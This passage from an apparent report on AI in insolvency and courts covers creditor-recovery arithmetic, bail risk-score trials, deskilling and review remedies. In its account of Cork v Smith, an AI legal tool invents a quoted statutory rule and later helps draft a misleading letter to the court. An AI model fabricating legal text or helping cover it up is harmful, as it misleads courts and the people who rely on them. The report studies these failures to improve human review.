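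The recommendation is also easily reversed. If the buyer reduced the offer to 6.5 million, the threshold would fall to about 55 per cent, and the software would recommend restructuring. The estimate of 60 per cent is unlikely to be precise enough for such a close decision. Steffek knew of no study that predicted insolvency decisions. Much also depends on facts outside the records, such as whether the main paint supplier will keep delivering.

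Suppose better information raised the chance of success to 70 per cent. The restructuring would then be worth 7.35 million, but the bank would still expect only 5.25 million. The unsecured creditors could offer the bank about 1.1 million of the 3.0 million they would receive if the plan succeeds, perhaps as extra interest or shares in the company. The bank would then expect about 6.0 million, as much as from the sale, and the unsecured creditors about 1.3 million. At 60 per cent, no deal could leave both sides better off on average, because the restructuring would be worth less in total than the sale.

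Software could find that deal in seconds. Gurrea-Martínez cites the law professor Horst Eidenmüller's argument that AI could end negotiations as we know them. It may well make them shorter, but the bank could agree with every figure and still refuse the risk. The company's accounts don't show whether the bank is willing to take it.

Unsecured creditors also differ among themselves. If the practitioner accepts the joiner's claim in full, the joiner gets 500 euros from the sale, or either 1,500 euros or nothing from the restructuring. The restructuring would pay him 900 euros on average, but if he needs 500 euros this month to pay for timber, he has good reason to vote for the sale.

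The costs left out of the table would fall mainly on people like him. An older American study that Gurrea-Martínez cites put the direct costs of insolvency at about 7.5 per cent of a firm's value, which is about 0.5 million on a sale for 7.0 million. If that were paid before any creditor, the bank would still recover its loan in full, but the unsecured creditors would lose half of their 1.0 million. They therefore have the most to gain if AI makes the practitioner's preparation cheaper.

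### The vote, the court and the practitioner's own risk

Many small creditors never vote because their share is too small to justify the effort. Gurrea-Martínez recommends online meetings and voting to encourage them to take part. He also describes an auction in which creditors choose between bidders' cash offers and restructuring proposals. A buyer's binding offer of 7.0 million, for example, is better evidence of the company's value than a model's estimate, although a restructuring proposal would still need a forecast.

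In the UK, a court can impose a restructuring plan on a group of creditors that voted against it. One condition is that the group would be no worse off than under the most likely alternative. If that alternative is the sale, the bank would be worse off under the plan, with an expected 5.0 million instead of 6.0 million. If the buyer isn't serious and the alternative is liquidation, the bank would get 5.0 million either way. The judge therefore has to decide how credible the buyer is before she can use the software's comparison.

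The practitioner may have to act before any vote, because a buyer can withdraw and shops lose staff and customers quickly. She is also personally liable if she mishandles the case, which gives her a reason to check the software's work but can also make her too cautious. Hardly anyone could blame her for selling at 7.0 million, but if she restructures and recovers 3.5 million, the bank will ask why she turned the buyer away. A recommendation from the software to sell would protect her further from blame. She should therefore record why she chose the sale and what the unsecured creditors stood to lose by it, so that they can challenge her reasons.

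Once the liquidator has settled the claims and their ranking, paying the creditors is mostly arithmetic, and ordinary software can do it. She will then want her release, which ends most of her liability for her conduct of the case, though a court can still pursue her for misusing the company's money. A request for such a release led to the best-documented AI failure in an insolvency case so far.

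### The invented rule in Cork v Smith

*Re an Office-Holder; Cork v Smith* (Mullen, 2026), a High Court judgment of 22 May 2026, concerns an application that began as routine. Mark Smith, an insolvency practitioner in England, was moving to another firm, and Anthony and Stephen Cork applied to the court to transfer a small number of his cases to a replacement. Judges nearly always decide such applications without a hearing, alongside the day's other electronic paperwork and with no time set aside.

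Under the draft order, the court would also release Smith from liability. The law clearly allows the court to do this for administrators, but when the court removes a liquidator, the Insolvency Act provides for the government to grant the release on application. On 20 March Judge Mullen asked the applicants' solicitors, Pinsent Masons, what power the court had to release Smith.

A junior associate put the question to an AI program the firm was piloting. The first answer relied on a rule that is actually about access to court files. The associate then asked about rule 12.37, under which the firm had made the application. The program's answer was that paragraph 5 expressly allowed the court to release the outgoing practitioner. When the associate asked for the exact words, the program produced a full quotation in the style of the official rules, with a warning to check the wording on the government's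 legislation website.

The associate emailed the text to a senior associate without mentioning AI. The senior associate had once looked for such a power and found none. But she knew courts had sometimes granted these releases, so she assumed her colleague had found what she had missed.

On 30 March the program drafted a letter to the court. The partner in charge assumed the quotation was accurate and approved the letter at 1.10 p.m. The senior associate only skimmed it, because the partner had already checked it, and approved it an hour later. At 2.27 p.m. the junior associate asked the program about the rule again. This time it could not retrieve the official text, and it advised verifying the quotation or, failing that, presenting the words as a paraphrase. The junior associate removed the quotation marks but left the text in italics after the words "provides as follows", and sent the letter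 at 2.51 p.m.

Mullen was surprised to learn of a clear rule he had never noticed in a chapter he sometimes consulted. He looked it up on the legislation website and in a textbook. The real rule 12.37(5) covers who may apply when one of the outgoing practitioners is an administrator. He then searched the rules for phrases from the letter and found none.

When the court asked where the quotation came from, the associate went back to the program and eventually pasted in the real rule. The program replied that the quoted text did not exist and that the honest response was to admit this. It drafted an apology, which the associate told it to remove.

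The senior associate still believed that proper research had been done. She wrote that the letter should apologise and call the text a summary drawn from "X Y and Z". The associate pasted her message into the program, which replaced "X Y and Z" with real provisions. This second letter, which the partner did not see, was also misleading. It apologised for confusion and explained reasoning that had never taken place.

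Mullen ordered the lawyers to explain themselves, and the firm handed over 59 pages of the associate's exchanges with the program. He publicly admonished the firm, the partner and the senior associate, but accepted that neither supervisor had meant to mislead him. The firm had already reported itself to the solicitors' regulator. Mullen left the associate's conduct to the regulator and decided against contempt proceedings. Parts of his account are provisional because the associate gave no evidence. He did not hold the practitioners responsible, and they got their transfer order through new solicitors.

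The firm's policy warned of invented output and required people to check it. Two senior lawyers approved the first letter. Their review was formally a human checkpoint, but neither knew that the text came from AI, and one relied on the other's approval. The partner, who had more than 25 years' experience, did not look up the statute, although a commentary on Mondaq argues that a senior practitioner would do so instinctively.

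Every warning appeared in the junior associate's chat, where the people with authority to stop the letter could not see it. A better process would keep such warnings attached to the draft until someone had resolved them. The firm could also have software compare every quotation with the official text, as the Los Angeles court tool does with passages from the case file. This check would have caught the invented words, but not a misreading of a real rule.

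Mullen points out that because nobody opposed the application, no other lawyer was likely to notice the mistake. He caught it because the rule conflicted with what he remembered. If he had signed the order, the invented rule might never have been discovered, so the known cases are weak evidence of how often this happens. He also thought that a frank explanation after the first letter might have ended the matter without further action.

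### Professional guidance and current practice

The case appeared while insolvency firms were still at an early stage with AI. R3, the UK trade body for insolvency and restructuring professionals, surveyed its members for a 2026 report with the firm Alph4. Scottish Financial News' *AI adoption growing slowly among insolvency professionals, R3 finds* gives the main results:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
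|---|---|
| Have digitised the intake of documents | 81% |
| Use tools such as Copilot or ChatGPT | 52% |
| Use machine learning or AI agents | Fewer than 10% |
| Expect AI to save time and improve efficiency | More than 90% |
| Expect AI to change the skills the profession needs | More than 75% |
| Think current rules and standards deal adequately with AI | 11% |

The 81 per cent should not count as AI use, since a firm can digitise its post with a scanner. The survey also measures what people report and expect, and members interested in AI were probably more likely to answer. The 11 per cent is still striking. Respondents also worry about confidentiality and whether their professional insurance covers work done with AI. Doubt about insurance is a strong reason for someone who is personally liable to wait.

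The use of AI in insolvency work may vary by country. Ng, in *Restructuring experts turn to AI*, reports that in Hong Kong AI has moved from trials to everyday use across much of the profession. Corporate insolvencies there rose by 45 per cent to 589 in the eleven months to November 2025, which gave firms a reason to look for faster methods.

UK practitioners do not yet appear to have any binding rules specific to AI. In its report, R3 complains of "the absence of clear regulatory guidance" and asks regulators to clarify what they expect on data security, human oversight, quality checks and disclosure. The Insolvency Service's *Second review of the Insolvency (England and Wales) Rules 2016*, a consultation that closed on 6 October 2026, covers AI but proposes no specific reform. According to Pinsent Masons, the Insolvency Service asked how practitioners use AI, whether they disclose this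 when carrying out statutory functions, and whether the rules hinder its use. The government must respond by 6 April 2027.

Insolvency practitioners' general professional duties already apply when they use AI. *AI in practice* (Menzies, 2026), an article for the Scottish accountants' body ICAS, draws lessons from Cork v Smith for ICAS members. They must check technical content against authoritative sources and supervise AI-assisted work as strictly as any other work, and the ICAS ethics code requires safeguards when they use technology. R3 has also published advice that AI "should not be treated as the final authority". Clayton Utz's *AI in restructuring and insolvency*, which covers Australia, also starts from practitioners' existing duties. None of this guidance specifies whether a practitioner may rely on a claims list after checking one entry in ten. The EU's AI Act probably doesn't treat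 her as a judicial authority, so it would not settle the question either.

India's insolvency board requires practitioners to sell a liquidated company's assets through a single online auction platform, but it does not seem to have made similar binding rules for AI. Mint's *India's insolvency framework must adapt to AI* says AI can help process claims and evaluate rescue plans, provided that people examine the output critically. It adds that practitioners will need to understand the AI tools that insolvent companies used. If software set the paint company's prices, for example, the practitioner may have to find out whether the company was selling at a loss.

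Academic writers mostly reach the same position. *Artificial intelligence and liquidation*, a 2026 article by Zhang and Zhao in the *International Insolvency Review*, separates what AI already does in liquidations from how it may change professional duties and from the "fantasy" of winding up companies with minimal human intervention. Zhang and Zhao want AI to support practitioners under "meaningful human oversight", with systems that others can audit. The article makes a legal argument and does not test any tool. As with the UK's data protection statute, much depends on how "meaningful" is interpreted. For the paint company, a workable minimum would be that the practitioner can explain the 60 per cent figure and has checked how the recommendation would change if that figure were wrong.

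### Very small firms

The case for automation is strongest where a practitioner would cost more than the creditors could recover. Suppose a café closes with equipment worth 12,000 euros and debts of 80,000. If a procedure run by a practitioner costs 8,000 euros, the creditors share 4,000, or 5 cents for each euro they are owed. If an automated procedure costs 1,000, they share 11,000, or nearly 14 cents per euro. Gurrea-Martínez observes that many very small firms cannot afford insolvency proceedings, so without automation they may have no procedure.

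Spain has a simplified procedure for very small businesses that runs entirely online, with standard forms and electronic auctions. In 2022 the European Commission proposed electronic auctions in simplified liquidations across the EU, but a later text left out the rules for those liquidations. An online procedure can send notices, collect claims and sell a coffee machine without any difficult decisions, and much of this work needs no AI.

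Gurrea-Martínez goes further and suggests that a chatbot could do the initial sorting of firms into those to rescue and those to liquidate. This fits poorly with his advice to start with tasks that don't require complex decisions. The café's accounts may show a year of losses because the street outside was closed for roadworks. An owner without a lawyer might accept the chatbot's answer and close a business that would have recovered. The chatbot could instead ask about unusual events and explain what rescue and liquidation would each involve, but a person should speak to her before she gives up the business.

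The creditors are unlikely to correct a mistake, since few will spend time on a case that might pay them 50 euros. If the owner gave the van to her sister a month before filing, an automated procedure might sell the coffee machine and close the case without anyone asking about the van. A simple rule could send a case to a person whenever the records show a transfer to a relative, a creditor disputes a figure or the owner wants to keep trading. Checking a random sample of the remaining cases would show what the rule misses.

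Another question in the UK consultation is whether courts still need to handle certain uncontested applications. Moving these out of court would save small companies money, and an official could do many of the same checks. But Cork v Smith was an uncontested application, so whoever took over from the court would need to know the rules well enough to suspect a false one, and have time to look it up.

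## Whether human review changes outcomes and preserves expertise

The judge in Cork v Smith caught an invented rule because he knew the real ones. To learn how often review works, we need studies of many decisions rather than a single case. Most of the field evidence comes from American criminal courts, where judges see a risk score before they decide on bail or a sentence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed this research and concluded that the scores have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

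The review also found no evidence that judges rely too much on risk scores. Judges override them often, and in a study from Virginia the scores' influence fell over time. This is reassuring about risk scores, but most are simple formulas that add up points for a few recorded facts, and a judge can probably set aside a number more easily than a finished draft with reasons. The older evidence is also weak. In one analysis of 22 observational studies that the review cites, more than half had a serious risk of bias.

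### The trial in Dane County

The first randomised trial with real judges took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, the judge either sets cash bail or releases the defendant on a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history to estimate the risk that the defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then turns these estimates into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond.

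Only some of the judges' cases came with the PSA. A court employee numbered the cases as they arrived, which made the allocation essentially random, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the trial. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Sometimes the defence lawyer added details about the defendant's job, family and how long they had lived in the area.

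Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial.

| Recommendation and decision | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| PSA cash bail, judge signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| PSA signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 | 70 |
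| Agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it three times out of four, which looks like a strong influence. But judges who had not seen it reached the same result in 70 per cent of cases anyway. The recommendation therefore raised agreement by only about 6 cases in 100. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70 per cent as the rate at which judges followed the PSA, but in these counts that figure belongs to the cases without it.)

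The researchers could not directly observe whether the judges' decisions got better, because when a judge sets cash bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. Random allocation overcomes this problem, as a simplified example shows.

Suppose each group has 100 defendants, and in each group the same unknown number, x, would reoffend if released on a signature bond. Without the PSA, judges release 75 people on signature bonds, of whom 16 reoffend and 59 don't. With the PSA, they also release 75, but 15 reoffend and 60 don't, so the PSA prevents one wrong release. Of the 100 − x people in each group who would not reoffend, 41 − x get cash bail unnecessarily without the PSA and 40 − x get it with the PSA. That difference is one whatever the value of x, so the researchers can measure the change in errors without knowing the total number of errors.

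In the real data, the PSA did not significantly change judges' error rates for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. Judges also did not reliably override it in the right cases. The analysis used interim data from about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, so the full results could differ.

The PSA alone would have done worse than the judges, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. Human review therefore changed outcomes, probably for the better, even though the PSA did little to help the judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and it too was harsher than the judges. This is a weak test of current models, and Llama 3 saw only the facts that go into the PSA, not the police officer's account.

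The design of an experiment can affect its result. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models how a judge might respond more to recommendations if she sees them in a larger share of her cases. In the Dane County experiment, about half the cases included a recommendation, so the effect could be larger in a court that used the PSA in every case.

### Larger effects in Utah and Kentucky

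A newer trial suggests that the effect may be more than modest in some courts. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where judges again received the PSA in a random selection of cases. The judges decided from the papers, without a hearing, so the setting was closer to an undefended debt claim than Dane County's was.

Utah's judges were much harsher than the PSA recommended. They imposed cash bail against its recommendation in 52.7 per cent of all cases when they did not see it, and in 46.1 per cent when they did. Seeing it also raised the share of defendants released without cash bail from 18.3 to 23.6 per cent, an increase of more than a quarter that is unlikely to be due to chance. Judges' agreement with the PSA rose by about six percentage points, much as in Dane County. But the changes in Utah mostly favoured release, while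 in Dane County the changes towards release and towards cash bail roughly cancelled out.

Whether the Utah decisions were better depends on how much harm one thinks cash bail does. Imai and colleagues calculated the results for many weightings of that harm. In general, the more heavily one weighs unnecessary bail, the better the decisions made with the PSA look, but for some weightings the data don't show which decisions were better.

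They also point out that a risk score predicts only what will happen if the judge releases the defendant, not whether bail would prevent it. The same problem arises in the joiner's case if the shopkeeper asks to pay in instalments. A model may correctly predict that he will miss a payment, but he might be just as unable to pay the whole sum at once. The judge needs a forecast for each choice, which is another reason to give her options.

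Bail judges in Kentucky received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others, which made it possible to compare decisions with and without them, without a planned experiment. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. In *Who decides?*, a plain-language account of the research, McKay (2025) emphasises that adding a recommendation changed decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same.

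Albright suggests that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge risks for a decision. If a defendant commits a crime after release, for example, the judge can say that she followed official advice. A liquidator who sells a business on the software's recommendation gets similar protection. A recommendation can therefore influence a decision even if it gives the person no new information.

### Accepting wrong advice and overriding right advice

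Human review fails when a judge accepts a wrong AI recommendation or rejects a right one. Courts and suppliers are likely to publish the override rate, which is the share of recommendations that judges reject, because it is easy to count, but it doesn't measure how often either failure happens.

The invented figures below are for three courts that each receive 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations. In each court, judges override 40 of them, or 4 per cent.

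| | Court A | Court B | Court C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 40 | 40 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 36 | 4 | 36 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 4 | 36 | 164 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 4 | 36 | 4 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 8 | 72 | 168 |

The 4 per cent figure alone does not distinguish Courts A, B and C. Court A has good software and careful judges. Court B has the same software, but its judges override the wrong cases and would make fewer mistakes if they overrode none. In Court C, review prevents a net 32 mistakes, but the judges still accept most of the bad advice.

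A high override rate is just as hard to interpret. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American bail judges who could overrule an algorithm. According to the NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain. They were clearly not rubber-stamping, but 90 per cent of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices.

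The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the sample had only 62 judges, so this group is about six judges. The better judges were less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The weaker ones were more likely to detain people with an address in another state, although that predicts misconduct poorly. Both groups used information the algorithm lacked, but only the better judges seem to have known which information mattered.

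Decisions in Dane County would have been worse if most judges had overridden the algorithm less often. The studies covered different algorithms and courts and used different methods, and a judge who improves on a crude score may not improve on a better one. To know whether its judges should override less, a court would have to study them and its own software. It could then find out what the judges who override well are looking at and teach that to the others.

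In civil cases, it is harder to check whether a decision was correct. A bail court eventually learns whether a released defendant came back, but no later event can show whether the seven days in the joiner's contract ran from the end of the work. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see the same problem in enforcing the EU's rules, because proving automation bias requires knowing what the correct decision would have been, and this is often unknown.

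They also criticise how the Act divides responsibility. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but the causes of that bias include working conditions that only the court controls, such as a judge's heavy caseload. A warning on the judge's screen might satisfy the provider's duty without reducing that caseload.

### Two orders that skipped review

In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders in unrelated cases after litigants pointed out errors. FedScoop reports that the errors included misquotations and references to parties unconnected to the case. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges for an explanation, and they replied by letter in October.

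Neals had issued his decision on 30 June in a securities case involving CorMedix. In his letter, Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without authorisation, and that the decision was "released in error – human error". The intern had told nobody about using AI and had broken the policies of both the judge's chambers and the law school. The order contained quotations that did not exist, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI*.

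A law clerk in Judge Wingate's chambers used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile information from the case file. The court then published an early draft that had not gone through the usual review by several people. "It was a draft that should have never been docketed," Wingate wrote, as quoted in ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members led to error-riddled opinions*.

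According to the judges, the errors got through because the orders never went through the usual review. Yet the judges signed the final rulings in both cases (The Washington Times, 2025). A signature should be the last step of a review. If a judge can sign an order and the court can publish it before anyone has recorded a check, review in those chambers is only a custom, and nothing ensures that a person checks the order first.

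Each judge then changed how his chambers work. Particle News' *Judges Acknowledge AI-Driven Errors in Court Orders After Grassley Inquiry*, an aggregator's summary, lists the changes:

- **Neals** adopted a written ban on AI use by clerks and interns, and added further levels of review.
- **Wingate** ordered a second, independent review of drafts, and required staff to attach printed copies of the cited cases.

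The rule requiring printed copies is probably the most useful of these. Nobody can print a case that doesn't exist, so the rule works even when the reviewer doesn't know that AI wrote the draft. It would not catch a misreading of a real case unless somebody read the printout.

The ban looks weaker because the intern ignored the policy Neals's chambers already had. Writing the policy down may make it clearer but doesn't make a breach easier to detect. A total ban may also encourage staff to hide AI use that a reviewer needs to know about. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors thought courts had more to gain by learning to use the technology.

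Grassley acknowledged that both judges had taken steps to prevent a repeat but did not accept staff errors as an excuse. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, he compared the judges to a lawyer who blames a paralegal for a bad brief. The comparison is harsh on a judge whose intern concealed what happened, but it follows from the judge's duty to answer for the decision.

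Both orders came to light because litigants read them closely. An undefended case, such as Cork v Smith, would have had no opponent to do so.

### Whether reviewers keep their skill

The bail studies can't show deskilling because they measure decisions by people who learned their work without the software. Deskilling matters because every checkpoint described so far depends on someone who can tell when the software is wrong. During the making of the AI Act, the European Parliament warned in an opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote that people who trust AI too much "miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills", but the final recitals don't include that warning.

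Experienced staff can lose a skill, and trainees may never acquire it. A trainee in the firm handling the paint company's insolvency would once have checked several hundred simple claims against invoices and so learned what an ordinary claim looks like. If software matches 540 of the 600 claims, she sees only the 60 difficult ones. She may learn faster because the work is more interesting, or she may struggle to recognise an odd claim because she has seen so few normal ones. There is very little evidence from law and insolvency that would settle this.

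Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm that had relied on software for years to manage its records of fixed assets, such as machines and buildings. The staff's skills had declined, and the loss became obvious when the firm stopped using the software. One firm can't show how common this is, but the delay is worrying because, while the software worked, the firm had little reason to notice that its staff could no longer do the task.

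The most widely discussed figures come from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after it.

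The 19 doctors were all experienced, so a fall of about a fifth within months is striking. But the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed in the same period. The results also don't show whether the doctors had lost skill or were paying less attention. A doctor used to waiting for the software to mark a growth may search less carefully without it, and that might be quicker to reverse than a loss of skill.

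The result applies better to some legal tasks than to others. Searching a 55-page file for the date of the last payment is like looking for a small growth on a screen, since both are easy to miss, so I would expect a similar risk. Interpreting the seven-day clause is slower, and the judge has to put her reasoning into words, which may keep her in practice. The six-point fall is not an estimate of the effect on judges or liquidators.

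### Remedies and the evidence for them

The best-tested remedy is to decide before consulting the AI. In Noti and Chen's experiment, this improved people's final estimates and also seems to have taught them to estimate better on their own. People who saw the algorithm's figure after making each estimate matched or beat its accuracy with their first estimates 58 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for people who never saw advice.

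This is the opposite of deskilling, though only over 50 estimates by people with no expertise to lose. It makes sense, because people can compare the software's answer with their own, and learn from the difference, only if they have answered first. However, the remedy depends on a sincere first answer, and a judge in a hurry could write "1,400" without opening the file, just to get to the software's analysis.

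A court could also withhold advice in some cases, as Noti and Chen's selective system did. When they tested giving advice at random moments, the average score was 0.755. That is slightly below the 0.770 for people who always received advice after making their own estimate, but well above the 0.719 for people who received none.

People may trust advice too readily when they receive it only occasionally. Participants accepted 31 per cent of the advice when they always received it, 74 per cent when the software chose when to give it, and 68 per cent when the timing was random. Rarity seems to be the main reason they trusted the occasional advice more. If a court's software gives advice only occasionally, a judge may assume that there is a good reason for it even when there isn't.

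Data from Dane County suggest that the gain for real judges might be small. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated the best rule for when to show judges the PSA, using new crimes as the outcome. The rule would show the PSA only for defendants with fairly high risk scores and a warning of violence, and would reduce the judges' error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

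Planting errors in the material people review measures their attention as well as encouraging it. Airports do this by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. A court could put false dates, invented quotations and misread clauses into AI summaries of closed cases and mix those summaries with reviewers' normal work.

Suppose a court plants 25 errors in a month and its reviewers catch 15, or 60 per cent. In the same month they catch 30 real errors. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, there were about 50 (30 ÷ 0.6), and reviewers missed 20. The court couldn't work this out from an override rate. The estimate of missed errors will be too low if the planted errors are crude, so they should include accurate quotations that don't support the point they are cited for. There seems to be no published trial of this method in a court. Reviewers may resent it unless the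 court uses the results to reduce workloads as well as to find fault.

Finally, staff could regularly do some work without AI. There is also no direct evidence that this helps, but it need not take much extra time. In the Los Angeles debt cases, the averages in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* imply that unaided review takes about 1.5 minutes longer per file. If reviewers handled a random tenth of 30,000 files a year without the assistant, they would spend about 75 extra hours. Trainees should probably do a much larger share unaided, at least until they can reliably find the common defects.

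Choosing the files for unaided review at random would also give the court a comparison group like the one in Dane County. The court could see how often reviewers reach the software's answer without having seen it, and whether their unaided accuracy falls from year to year. But the law students in the Los Angeles study made nearly twice as many mistakes without the assistant, and a debtor should not lose a case because his file was picked for practice. The reviewer could therefore record her own answers first, then run the assistant and look into any differences before the court enters judgment.
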